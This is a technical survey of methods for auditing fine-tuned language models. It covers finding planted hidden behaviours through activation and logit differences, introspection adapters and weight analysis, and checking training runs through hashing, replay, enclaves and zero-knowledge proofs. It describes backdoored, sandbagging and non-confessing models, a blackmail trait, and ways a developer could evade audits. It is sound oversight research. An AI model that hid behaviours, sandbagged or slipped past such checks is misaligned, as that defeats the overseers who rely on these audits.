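Nobody knows everything an ordinary fine-tuned model has learned, so it is hard to tell whether a comparison of two models has missed something. Researchers therefore train a model to do something they have chosen, such as recommending risky investments, and ask an auditor who hasn't seen the training data to name the planted behaviour. An auditor who fails would probably also miss a similar behaviour that arose by accident.

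### How the tests work

In most of these tests, the auditor is a language model working as an agent, so researchers can repeat an audit many times. The agent chats with the model under test and may also receive the output of an auditing tool. A second language model grades the agent's answer against the behaviour that was actually planted. Researchers also run the same agent without the tool as a baseline, because some models reveal a planted behaviour to anyone who talks to them.

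Several groups use AuditBench, a set of 56 models covering 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. Sheshadri and colleagues, who described the set in 2026, planted each behaviour in some models with example conversations and in others with invented documents. They then trained the models not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or KTO, which trains models on answers marked as desirable or undesirable.

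An agent investigating an AuditBench model submits ten guesses and succeeds if any of them is right, which is a lenient standard. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so a high success rate doesn't show that the agent would recognise a model without one.

### Reading the average difference in activity

One of the simplest methods needs no training at all. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 passages of web text through a model before and after fine-tuning. At the middle layer, they averaged the difference in activity at each of the first five tokens:

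δ = average of (h(tuned) − h(base))

The passages had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues interpreted this average using the logit lens and a related tool called Patchscope. Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt that sets up a pattern of repeated words, and the model's next token shows which word the vector resembles. They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of δ to its activity.

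The outputs often made the planted behaviour obvious. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a steered model that had learned a preference for cats offered a "cozy cat coffee". Another model, trained on risky financial advice, answered the same request with tips about high-growth stocks.

Minder and colleagues tested 33 models with planted behaviours. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave bad advice, six hid a word in a guessing game, and one had a preference for cats. A GPT-5 agent tried to work out what each model had learned, and a grader scored its answer from 1 to 5. A score of 2 meant roughly that the agent had found the broad topic, and a 4 required specific details.

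| What the agent had | Scored at least 2 | Scored at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of δ and 5 test prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Readings of δ only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 test prompts, no readings | 39% | 1% |

The readings clearly helped, mostly by revealing the topic of a model's training. An overseer could usually tell that a model had been trained on baking, but much less often which false claims about baking it had learned.

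### Reading the change in output probabilities

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look at the end of the computation instead of the middle. Before a model turns its output into probabilities, it gives every token a score, called a logit. For each token v in a context x, they compute

Δ(v) = logit of v in the tuned model − logit of v in the base model

They do this at each of the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 contexts. In each context, they list the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most. They then rank each token by how many lists it appears on. A token the model never writes can still rank high if fine-tuning raised its score in many contexts.

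In tests on Qwen3 1.7B models that had learned false facts about cakes, the agent did better with these token lists than with activation differences. But Kocher and colleagues compared their method only with the logit-lens version of activation differences. Minder's group had got better results with the Patchscope version, so the advantage over that version may be smaller.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic designed a harder test, an auditing game, in 2025. Their model had learned 52 false claims about the preferences of reward models, the models that score answers during RL, such as that they favour recipes containing chocolate. It had also learned to exploit these supposed preferences and to hide that it was doing so. On a public replica built from Llama 3.3 70B, Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 claims.

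This would help an auditor begin, but a token only suggests which topic to investigate. The fifth token on the list was "Kotlin", a programming language, and the bias behind it was a belief that reward models penalise a particular feature of that language. Kocher and colleagues also already had a list of biases to match the tokens against. They counted "Tech" and "math" as hits, but an auditor without that list could easily have overlooked them.

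The choice of text also matters, and an auditor has to guess which kinds to try. With multilingual text, the method brought up many colour words, which matched a bias about colours in Spanish answers. With school mathematics problems, it brought up "odds", which matched a bias about how to write probabilities.

Kocher and colleagues also tried the method on a Llama 70B model that had no planted behaviour and was trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning. The top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". Rank-1 adapters and transcoder adapters had revealed the same hesitation in other models, but those methods took far more work.

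### Training a model to describe its own change

Token lists leave the interpretation to the auditor. Goel and colleagues tried to get the interpretation from the model itself, with the trained add-on that names a model's hidden topic. They call the method Diff Interpretation Tuning. It needs a large collection of fine-tuned models with known behaviours, which researchers can build as follows:

1. Choose a behaviour and write a short description of it, y.
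2. Have a language model act out the behaviour, and fine-tune a copy of the base model on its answers. This gives a weight change Δ.
3. Repeat with hundreds or thousands of other behaviours.
4. Train one adapter A, shared by all the copies, to make each copy describe its own behaviour when asked.

The loss for step 4 is

L = −Σ log π(next token of y | question and the tokens of y so far), computed with weights W + Δ + A

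Training changes only A. To audit a new model made from the same base model, an overseer adds A to the new model and asks that model what it has learned.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) scaled this up by building 682 models in eight categories, as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Some models had harmless quirks, such as bringing up tidal pools in any conversation, and others downplayed fire risks or answered mathematics questions correctly only if given a password. The main adapter learned from six of these categories.

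They also added a second training stage to reduce invented answers. The adapter described models it had not seen, a language model scored the descriptions for accuracy, and they used DPO to train the adapter to give more accurate descriptions.

On AuditBench, an agent with this adapter found the planted behaviour 59% of the time. The next-best tool, which only prompts the model and reads its output, reached 53%. The best earlier tool that uses the model's internals reached 44%. Prompting did well for an approach that needs far fewer resources, so an overseer might reasonably try it first.

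### Two ways to get more training examples

Each labelled example for an introspection adapter is a whole fine-tuned model, so examples are expensive. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, make extra ones by averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models:

merged model = λ · (model 1) + (1 − λ) · (model 2)

The merged model tends to show a mixture of both behaviours. A language model combines the two descriptions into one, and the merged model and its combined description become a new training example without further fine-tuning.

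In ordinary training on 520 original models, the adapter's performance peaked after about 300 steps, when it had been trained on each model around 18 times and was memorising them. It kept improving when merged models were added. The share of correct self-reports on AuditBench rose by 4.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 31%, which implies a rise from about 15% to 20%.

*LoRAcles* (2026) describes another solution. The researchers train many small LoRA adapters on ordinary documents, then train a language model, called a LoRAcle, to answer questions about those documents given only an adapter's weights. Nobody has to invent behaviours or describe them, so the researchers could use up to 100,000 adapters. Unlike an introspection adapter, a LoRAcle reads a compressed form of the weight change and never runs the fine-tuned model, according to *LoRAcle*, the model card for one version.

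*LoRAcles* reports the best results yet on AuditBench, but the published scores are hard to compare. *dynamic loracle qwen3 14b*, another model card, reports a peak score of 48.2%, counting a success if any of six answers is right.

| Method | Model | What counts as a success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with an introspection adapter | Llama 3.3 70B | Any of ten guesses | 59% |
| Agent with the next-best tool | Llama 3.3 70B | Any of ten guesses | 53% |
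| LoRAcle | Qwen3-14B | Any of six answers | 48% |
| Introspection adapter with merged models | Qwen3-14B | Each answer counts separately | about 20% |
| Introspection adapter without them | Qwen3-14B | Each answer counts separately | about 15% |

The counting rule makes a large difference to the scores. If each answer had an independent 15% chance of being right, at least one of six would be right 62% of the time (1 − 0.85⁶). Real answers from one model aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, the table can't show whether a LoRAcle beats an introspection adapter. According to the same model card, loose wording in the reference descriptions can also inflate scores by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5.

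### Behaviours of an unfamiliar kind

An overseer mostly worries about behaviours that nobody thought to put in the training set. Goel's topic adapter failed on news stories, and an adapter trained on news stories failed on hidden topics. It scored 1.22 out of 5, about the same as having no adapter.

Shenoy and colleagues did better by using more varied examples, but the gap remains large. They trained Qwen3-14B adapters on one to seven categories of behaviour. The share of correct answers on new behaviours from the training categories rose from 20.5% with one category to 64.4% with seven. On AuditBench, it rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then stopped improving.

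The mix of categories also has effects that are hard to predict. Adding models with harmless behaviours to the training set cut correct reports of certain misaligned behaviours from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that so many harmless examples taught the adapter not to report anything harmful.

These adapters still barely work on part of AuditBench. For models trained on invented documents and then trained with KTO not to confess, merging added only 0.36 points. Boëlle and colleagues say that the ordinary adapter was barely better than no adapter on these models. They also expect models trained with RL, where reward hacking is most likely, to remain difficult.

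The model with 52 biases shows another limit. Its answers revealed 2 of them without an introspection adapter and 16 with one. Even with the adapter, its answers never revealed the aim that connected the biases, which was to get a high score from the reward model.

### False reports

Introspection adapters also report behaviours that aren't there. Shenoy and colleagues describe the rate of false reports as high, particularly when they apply the adapter to the original base model. Many of the reported behaviours then come from the adapter's training set. *LoRAcles* also warns of invented answers.

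A weak signal is hard to use when models also report behaviours they don't have. The UK AI Security Institute had built models that sandbag, meaning they deliberately do badly on certain tests, and ten detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. With an introspection adapter, these models reported some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, but AuditBench models that don't sandbag also reported it in 15.8% of theirs.

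The difference is encouraging because earlier methods had found so little. But an overseer checking a single suspicious model would see it claim to sandbag in a third of its answers, and couldn't interpret that rate without knowing what is normal for similar models. The adapter also failed to identify the circumstances in which the models sandbagged.

For now, a self-report is best treated as a lead to check. If a model says that it introduces errors when asked to correct spelling, an overseer can give it misspelled text and see whether it adds errors. A claim that the model behaves badly after a password the overseer doesn't know is much harder to check.

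### Behaviours that need a trigger

Naming a hidden behaviour has proved much easier than naming its trigger. Goel and colleagues trained an adapter that was good at naming topics a model would mention only after a secret code. It did almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character, a kind of trigger absent from its training. But when they trained an adapter to report the code itself, it did no better than guessing.

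Goel and colleagues speculate that the two tasks differ as running a program differs from reversing it. Suppose a program prints "yes" only if a scrambled version of the input matches a stored value. Anyone who reads the code can see that it might print "yes", but finding an input that makes it do so may be practically impossible. Similarly, a model may be able to produce its hidden behaviour without being able to work out what would trigger it.

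Shenoy's group saw the same pattern in nine models that refused harmful requests in plain text but answered them in a cipher. They had a language model summarise each model's self-reports into five guesses. On average, one of the five was right 57.8% of the time, and the method worked at least once for seven of the nine models. The reports described answering harmful requests but never mentioned the cipher. During fine-tuning, the cipher's name appeared only in the user's messages, which the models weren't trained to write.

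*LoRAcles* reports the first tool with some success at naming triggers, though only semantic ones, such as a subject or a type of request. It cannot identify a trigger that is a random password.

### Reading the weights directly

All the methods so far except LoRAcles run the fine-tuned model. Researchers can also study the weight change itself by applying singular value decomposition (SVD) to the difference between the tuned and original weights and examining the strongest components. TinyLoRA also uses SVD, but to find the strongest directions in the original weights.

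Zhong and Raghunathan, in *Weight diff SVD for LLM monitoring*, report that these directions correspond to behaviours the model learned in fine-tuning. They monitor the model as it runs, and if its activity lines up unusually well with one of the directions, it may be using something it learned in fine-tuning. They report almost perfect detection when a model uses a backdoor, which is a behaviour someone has hidden behind a trigger.

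As *Watch the Weights* (2025) points out, methods based on a model's activity usually need text similar to the training data, which an auditor searching for an unknown trigger doesn't have at the start. The weights contain the change either way. But the paper's monitor can detect a backdoor only when somebody uses the trigger, so it doesn't help an auditor find one beforehand.

*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) tests whether backdoors can be found before an adapter is used, from only the strengths of the parts that make up its weight change. A backdoor usually links one trigger to one response, so a single part may dominate. If the parts have strengths 8, 1 and 1, the first accounts for 97% of the squared total, compared with 33% if all three are equal. The researchers computed five statistics of this kind for 400 clean adapters and 100 with backdoors. Their detector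 was 97% accurate, with false alarms on under 2% of the clean adapters.

The detector is an improvement over calling every adapter clean, which would have been right 80% of the time. It would still be awkward to use on a large public collection, because if one adapter in a thousand had a backdoor, a false-alarm rate of 2% would produce about 20 false alarms for each backdoored adapter. A clean adapter trained on one simple task might also look suspicious.

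*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* proposes using SVD to get confessions from AuditBench models. The auditor keeps only the strongest part of each weight change and asks the resulting model about its behaviour. The hope is that the strongest part contains the planted behaviour and the weaker parts contain the training not to confess. The post calls this speculative, since there is no strong theoretical reason to expect training to separate the two so neatly.

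### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

The main objection to these tests is that planted behaviours are unusually easy to notice. Researchers typically plant one by training on thousands of examples about a single subject, whereas a commercial chat model learns from a wide range of tasks. Minder and colleagues raise this objection to their own results and have good evidence for it.

They suspected that the average difference δ was a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by expecting cakes all the time. To test this, they removed the part of the change that lay along δ and left everything else alone:

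h' = h(tuned) − δ · ((h(tuned) − h(base)) · δ) / ‖δ‖²

This made all three tested models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents but made two of them better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect if δ was a habit that helped only on the training data. The third, a Gemma model, had changed so much that its result on web text was unclear.

They then mixed web text into the training data. With one web passage for every ten fine-tuning documents, the traces became much weaker. With equal numbers of each, none of the agents averaged above 2 out of 5. The models also learned the false facts less well when web text was mixed in. This effect was strongest in Llama 3.2 1B and much smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models, so a planted belief could remain in those models even as its traces weakened.

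Two more results support the objection. First, ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace of this kind, and training on a moderately broad subject left a weaker trace than narrow training did. Second, Minder and colleagues compared some of the narrowly trained models with the versions from before chat training, so that the difference included the effects of both stages. The agent still identified the planted facts about as well as in the original comparison. Training on tens of thousands of similar documents had outweighed everything the model learned from chat training, which an accidental side effect of a large training run is unlikely to do.

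They conclude that these models are poor stand-ins for realistic training, and advise researchers to mix in as much unrelated data as they can without losing the planted behaviour. They are still optimistic about testing with planted behaviours, provided the tests become harder. Their warning also applies to Delta-Crosscoder's ten successes out of ten, because its test models had learned the same kinds of behaviour.

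Later work partly answers the objection. Kocher's group tested mixtures with up to two web passages for every fine-tuning document, and Diff Mining beat activation differences at every ratio. For some of the models in Shenoy's training set, only 6% to 15% of the training examples showed the quirk. These are improvements, but each of those models still had one planted subject or quirk in otherwise ordinary data. *LoRAcles* says that its tool currently finds only the most salient changes, which limits its use beyond narrow fine-tuning.

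The objection matters less when the threat is narrow. A customer may fine-tune a model on one subject, or an attacker may publish an adapter with a backdoor, and both cases are quite similar to the tests. But an attacker who has read this research can also mix web text into the training data.

### What a failed search shows

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. A tool that finds such behaviours 59% of the time comes up with nothing, and the overseer has checked and rejected all its false leads. The remaining probability is

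0.10 × 0.41 / (0.10 × 0.41 + 0.90) = 4.4%

The search has reduced the risk by more than half. If the tool finds that kind of behaviour only 10% of the time, the same calculation gives a risk of 9.1%, so the search has barely reduced it. An overseer rarely knows which success rate applies, because the rates are measured on behaviours that somebody chose to plant.

A failed search is therefore decent evidence against a conspicuous behaviour learned in narrow training, but weak evidence against a rare behaviour learned in broad training or RL. It is even weaker evidence against a behaviour that appears only with a trigger. *Weights could be helpful for interpretation* describes a search through the weight changes of public models, including OLMo, Qwen and Llama. In OLMo, the search found directions related to prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and the researchers found similar text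 in a dataset used to train the model. But they said they could neither prove nor rule out backdoors, because they might not have had the right triggers.

An overseer could make a failed search more informative by mixing a planted behaviour into the same model's training data and checking whether the tool finds it. If it does, its failure to find other behaviours is some evidence that they are absent, but only if they are similar to the planted one. The overseer would need access to the training run to do this.

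### Answers to the four questions

These methods describe a change after fine-tuning has stored it somewhere in the model's weights, and nothing guarantees that the description is complete. Even the successful methods found only 16 of the 52 biases, or only tokens related to about a third of them.

The output is easy to read because it consists of ordinary sentences or lists of words. But the sentences may be false, and the lists usually indicate a subject but not what the model learned about it.

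Auditing doesn't reduce the fine-tuned model's performance, because the auditor works on a copy. Activation differences and Diff Mining take little compute. But training an introspection adapter requires hundreds of fine-tuned models, and the overseer has to build a new adapter for each base model.

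## Checking that the weights came from the declared training run

An overseer who reads an adapter or searches a fine-tuned model for hidden behaviour also has to check that the inspected change is the whole change and that it came from the declared training run. The developer might have changed other weights too, trained on undeclared data, or deployed a different model.

### Hashing the frozen weights

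If training was confined to an adapter, the first part of this check is easy because it can be done by comparing cryptographic hashes, or fingerprints, of files. The common hash function SHA-256 produces a fingerprint of only 256 bits. Changing one bit of a file produces a completely different fingerprint, and there is no publicly known practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint.

The overseer hashes the base model before and after training. If the hashes match, the base model is bit-for-bit identical, and anything new must be in the adapter.

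The developer must not be able to revise the first hash later. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, assume that a company selling fine-tuning publishes the hash of its base model. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, put that hash into a specification that both sides fix before training, and every later record contains the specification's fingerprint. In a test without this fingerprint, a provider could swap the base model without being caught.

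The hash has to cover everything else that is supposed to stay fixed, including the SAE for FSRL and the random matrices for TinyLoRA. It also has to cover the system prompt and the code that runs the model, because a developer could change the model's behaviour through either without changing the weights.

Merging the adapter into the base weights complicates the check, because the merged file's hash matches neither the adapter's nor the base model's. The overseer has to repeat the merge with the same number format and rounding, then hash the result, since rounding even one weight differently changes the hash. Even if the hashes match, the base model may have had a backdoor from the start.

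The hardest requirement to meet is that the deployed system is the one the overseer inspected. Most people use commercial models over the internet, and someone who hashed a file last week can't tell whether the same file is producing today's answers. AFTUNE, built by Jin, Zhang and colleagues, also addresses this problem. For each request, the provider records hashes of the model's activity at several depths, and the customer can later have part of the computation repeated and compared. But in bfloat16, ordinary rounding differences between machines were large enough that they could conceal an attacker's changes. Calculating with 32-bit numbers made the differences 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, but these numbers take up twice the memory.

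### Replaying parts of a run

Full fine-tuning changes the base weights, so their hash can't show that the change was legitimate. The overseer could repeat the whole run, but that would cost as much as the original. A cheaper approach is to replay a few parts of it:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the data, the settings and the starting weights by handing over their hashes.
2. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint and records hashes of the checkpoints and the data used at each step.
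3. After training, the developer seals the record. Each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so nobody can alter an old entry without changing all the later ones.
4. The overseer then picks some intervals at random.
5. The developer hands over the checkpoints and data for those intervals. The overseer checks them against the hashes, runs the training steps again and compares the results.

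The overseer must choose which parts of the run to check only after the developer has sealed the record, because a developer who knew the choice could cheat everywhere else. The checkpoints must also contain more than the weights. Xia and colleagues include the optimizer's running averages, the state of the random number generator, and the current position in the data and the learning-rate schedule, since any of these can change the next training step.

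Storing all these checkpoints takes a lot of space. *SciCheck* (2026) reduces the space needed by choosing intervals after each pass through the data, so the developer can delete the other checkpoints before starting the next pass.

A faithful replay can still give slightly different weights, because computers round as they add and different machines add in different orders. If a machine rounds to three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s together first, then adding 1,000, gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. An overseer can accept small differences, as SciCheck does, but a developer might hide tampering within the tolerance.

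The alternative is to make training exactly repeatable, which slows it down. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 training steps on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using matching hardware and software, and reproduced every step to the last bit. Their full recording system made training a 7B model 13% to 50% slower, and almost all of the slowdown came from making training exactly repeatable.

*OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small language model that anyone can check on ordinary hardware, including laptops. Its developers released all the pretraining data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Its main matrix calculations ran several times slower than usual. Partly for this reason, the developers trained it on about a tenth as much text as the comparable OLMo 2 1B, and it did worse on benchmarks.

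### The chance of catching one altered interval

Suppose a run has 100 intervals, the developer has altered one, and the overseer replays 10. The chance that the first replay misses the altered interval is 99/100. If it does, the chance that the second also misses is 98/99, and so on:

99/100 × 98/99 × … × 90/91 = 90/100

The overseer therefore has a 10% chance of catching the alteration. In general, if k of N intervals are altered and the overseer replays s of them, the chance of catching at least one is

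1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s intervals from N. With 10 replays, this comes to 42% for 5 altered intervals and 67% for 10.

A dishonest developer may need to alter only one interval, replacing the weights with entirely different ones and then training honestly from there. Every later interval would replay correctly because it starts from the altered weights. To have a 90% chance of catching this, the overseer would have to replay 90 of the 100 intervals.

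Random replay works better as a deterrent than as a way to catch a single act of cheating. A developer who cheats once in each of ten runs, with a 10% chance of being caught each time, has a 65% chance of being caught at least once. That risk deters cheating only if being caught has serious consequences.

### Replaying the most suspicious steps

ReplayAudit tries to improve these odds by focusing replays on steps that seem unusual. It is meant for customers who pay someone else to train a LoRA adapter and worry that the provider will skip updates or change the settings. The provider records the loss and the size of the weight update at every step. Once the record is sealed, the auditor ranks the steps by how far these numbers are from normal. About 80% of the replays go to the top 15% of steps, and the auditor picks the rest at random from the remaining steps.

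Xia and colleagues tested this on a 100-step run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They calculated how many steps an auditor would have to select for a 90% chance of picking an altered one, then measured how long each audit took.

| Alteration | Steps selected at random | Steps selected by ReplayAudit | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate multiplied by 4 at five steps | 37 | 12 | −49% |
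| Learning rate multiplied by 4 at ten steps | 20 | 6 | −67% |
| Five skipped updates | 37 | 46 | +38% |

None of the five skipped updates ranked in the top 15%, so most of the replays went to the wrong steps. The provider also writes the numbers that determine the ranking, so it could make an altered step look ordinary. Replaying that step would reveal the false numbers, but the ranking would make the auditor less likely to choose it.

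The savings are also a best case, because Xia and colleagues used their knowledge of the altered steps to calculate how many replays were needed. A real auditor wouldn't know whether the provider had changed the learning rate or skipped updates, so they couldn't tell whether the ranking would help.

In a separate test on a 7B model, the auditor picked ten steps at random and caught a false report at step 35. The provider had recorded an update of size zero, but the replay gave about 0.085. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training, even though it stopped at the eighth of its ten steps. Each replay starts from an earlier checkpoint, so the auditor had to replay 34 steps to check those eight, and an audit can therefore take much more work than the number of selected steps suggests.

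### Making the developer do the replays

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) moves most of this work to the developer. A second program runs alongside training, records every update, immediately replays about 1% of the updates, and writes the results into a signed certificate. An outside verifier mainly has to check the certificate.

Hashing billions of weights after every update would be slow, so the program first multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with few columns, then hashes the smaller result. Suppose one column of the random matrix is (1/3, 2/3, 2/3). If someone raises the second weight in a row by 0.3, that row's result rises by 0.2. They could cancel this by lowering the third weight by 0.3. But each extra column adds another sum that has to stay the same, so with 50 columns they would have to change at least 51 weights in the row.

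Liu and Sharma also attacked their own summary by trying to change a 100-million-parameter model's answers to chosen texts while keeping the summary the same. The summary detected every altered model they reported.

The system ran on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, it added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. It caught undeclared training text almost every time when there was enough of it, according to earlier research, to poison a model.

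But the undeclared text was spread evenly over the run. If the program replays each update with a probability of 1%, the chance of catching at least one of k altered updates is 1 − 0.99ᵏ. That chance is 1% for a single altered update and reaches 99% only at 459. A developer who could fit all the undeclared text into a few updates would probably not be caught.

The certificate also depends on a program that runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the developer can't alter or imitate it. This protection may be good enough for a research leaderboard, one of their intended uses, but an overseer of a company with skilled engineers and a strong motive to cheat would need something stronger.

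### Checking a run without seeing the weights

ReplayAudit's auditor sees the customer's data, the checkpoints and the weights, which many companies would refuse to show. AFTUNE keeps the weights hidden by replaying inside a secure enclave, a part of a processor designed to prevent even the machine's owner from reading or altering its contents. The enclave sends the customer only the result of the check.

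Enclaves have too little memory for a large model, so AFTUNE divides the run by layers as well as by steps. One block might cover 4 layers for 16 steps. The provider stores what goes into and out of each block, and the enclave replays one block at a time. For Qwen3-14B, this made full fine-tuning 11% to 28% slower, and each block took between 30 seconds and 2 minutes to check.

Storage is a bigger obstacle. For this model, the setting that used the least storage needed 179 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples, or nearly 9 terabytes for 100,000. AFTUNE also checks only a sample of blocks and accepts small rounding differences when it replays them.

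A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a calculation was done correctly, without sampling and without revealing the private data used. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), adapters are the natural place to start, because training them changes only a small part of the model, and the proofs for all the steps can be combined into one certificate.

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, report that proving one LoRA training step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds. At that rate, a run of 10,000 steps would need 47 to 87 hours of proving. The final proof was 4 to 6 megabytes, and a verifier could check it in under 0.2 seconds.

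These figures come from one group and need confirmation. Jin, Zhang and colleagues cite an overhead of up to 15 minutes for proving that a 13-billion-parameter model produced a single token. Proving a training step is a different task, but a training step normally takes more computation than producing a token.

Zero-knowledge proofs also don't hide everything. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the verifier has to know which training procedure the proof covers, and companies often treat that procedure as a trade secret.

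| System | Cost to the developer | How much it checks | What the checker sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Witnesses | Up to 19% more training time (2B model) | About 1% of updates | A certificate and the finished weights, plus the training data for a full check |
| ReplayAudit | 13% to 50% more training time (7B model) | Selected steps | Weights, checkpoints and data |
| AFTUNE | 11% to 28% more training time (14B model), plus storage | Selected blocks | The enclave's result |
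| Zero-knowledge proofs | 17 to 31 seconds per step | Every step | The procedure, but not the weights or private data |

ReplayAudit is the simplest choice for a customer who can see the weights, because it doesn't depend on disguised software or a secure chip. AFTUNE makes more sense when the provider won't share the weights. These systems were tested on pretraining or supervised training. For RL, the record would also have to cover the model's answers, their scores and the program that scored them.

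### What a verified record can't show

A developer can follow the declared procedure exactly and still produce a model with unwanted behaviour. Xia and colleagues say their audit cannot catch harmful data that the developer declared, because replaying a step only shows that the developer used that data. An overseer with access to the data might hope to read it and remove anything suspicious.

Google DeepMind published experiments in June 2026 that show why this often fails. Its interpretability team studied two traits of Gemini 3 Flash: refusing to believe that the year is 2026, and committing blackmail in a contrived test scenario. The team trained the base model on 10,000 prompts with example answers. Both traits appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but not when the answers came from the models used to train Ai2's Olmo.

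They then looked for the prompts responsible. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, an answer mentioned a date. Using Olmo's answers for those prompts and Gemini's for the rest removed the confusion about the year, but deleting the 734 prompts had almost no effect. The results were the same for blackmail, where the prompts were 540 that involved role play.

Deleting the obvious examples therefore left enough in the other answers to teach the trait, while replacing them taught the model something different. The team doesn't know whether the other answers contained mild versions of the trait or suggested a whole character that has it. Either way, an overseer with a perfect record of the run could find the examples most closely tied to a trait, delete them and still get a model with that trait.

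Tracing a behaviour to its training data can also succeed. Ai2 (2026), the nonprofit that develops Olmo, describes how Goodfire investigated a fault in Olmo 3. Training on preferred and rejected answers had improved the model overall but made it more willing to help with harmful requests, such as requests for dangerous instructions framed as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the change to individual examples in which the preferred answer helped with a harmful request and the rejected one didn't. It then tested changes to the data meant to reduce the fault without losing the other improvements.

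Goodfire's method also predicts what a model will learn from a dataset before the full training run, including behaviors nobody thought to test for. For example, one group of training data made Olmo more likely to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish, which a safety test would probably not have covered.

Ai2 doesn't say how much of the fault Goodfire removed, and it has an interest in showing that openness is useful. But both groups used the same method. They changed the data, trained again and compared the results, as Goodfire had done earlier when it deleted or reversed 30,000 preference examples for OLMo 2. Reading the data suggested where to look, but they had to retrain to find out whether a guess was right.

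For this work, hashes of the data are useless without the data itself. Goodfire needed the individual answers, the intermediate checkpoints, the training recipe and the tests, and Ai2 had published all of them. An overseer of a closed model would need the same material from the developer, and enough computing power to retrain.

### Who could do the checking

Companies rarely publish this material, so outside checks would have to happen inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) calls assessors "embedded" if their access is comparable to that of employees doing similar work, and notes that most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' internal systems.

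Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. One reason Anthropic gives for letting evaluators in is that it can't share some information publicly, including information about training. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes an earlier pledge by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that such evaluators would help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models.

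This is promising, but METR may still be unable to examine weight files or training records, because a company may keep those from most of its own employees. Gyges also argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to be independent and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Under the terms described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff can spend six weeks using a handful of models, reading the models' unedited reasoning, and reviewing selected alignment tests, safety documents and many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs. The published terms don't list access to weights, training datasets or checkpoints. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides, and Transluce says its access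 is not "employee-like".

The transcripts could be useful, since reward hacking often shows in what a model writes during training. But without a record sealed before they arrived, the assessors can't tell whether the transcripts are complete.

Apollo's project is more directly about training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI examining, among other things, whether training rewards models for undermining human control. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that this might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive,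 Sam Altman, promised in September.

Both companies can also redact what assessors publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Checks on weights and training records should be easier to publish than that kind of evidence, because a hash or a statement that 40 randomly chosen intervals replayed correctly reveals almost nothing about the model. An assessor working on site could replay the intervals on the company's hardware, hash the weights on the machines that serve customers, and publish the results without giving away a trade secret. The company would have to start keeping the record before training, because nobody can reliably create one afterward.

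### Answers to the four questions

Training may store the change in an adapter or across all the weights, and the checks don't alter that. Matching hashes of the base model show that an adapter holds the whole change, as long as the hashes cover everything outside the adapter that affects the model's answers. For full fine-tuning, the overseer can replay intervals of the declared run for evidence that it produced the finished weights, and replaying more intervals gives stronger evidence.

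A person with access can read the declared data and settings, but not what the model learned from them. Recording a run mostly takes time and storage. In tests by Xia and colleagues, making training exactly repeatable changed a model's accuracy at predicting the next token by at most 0.011 percentage points. Akgül and colleagues had to replace some calculations with approximations that are easier to prove, which raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2% to 3%.
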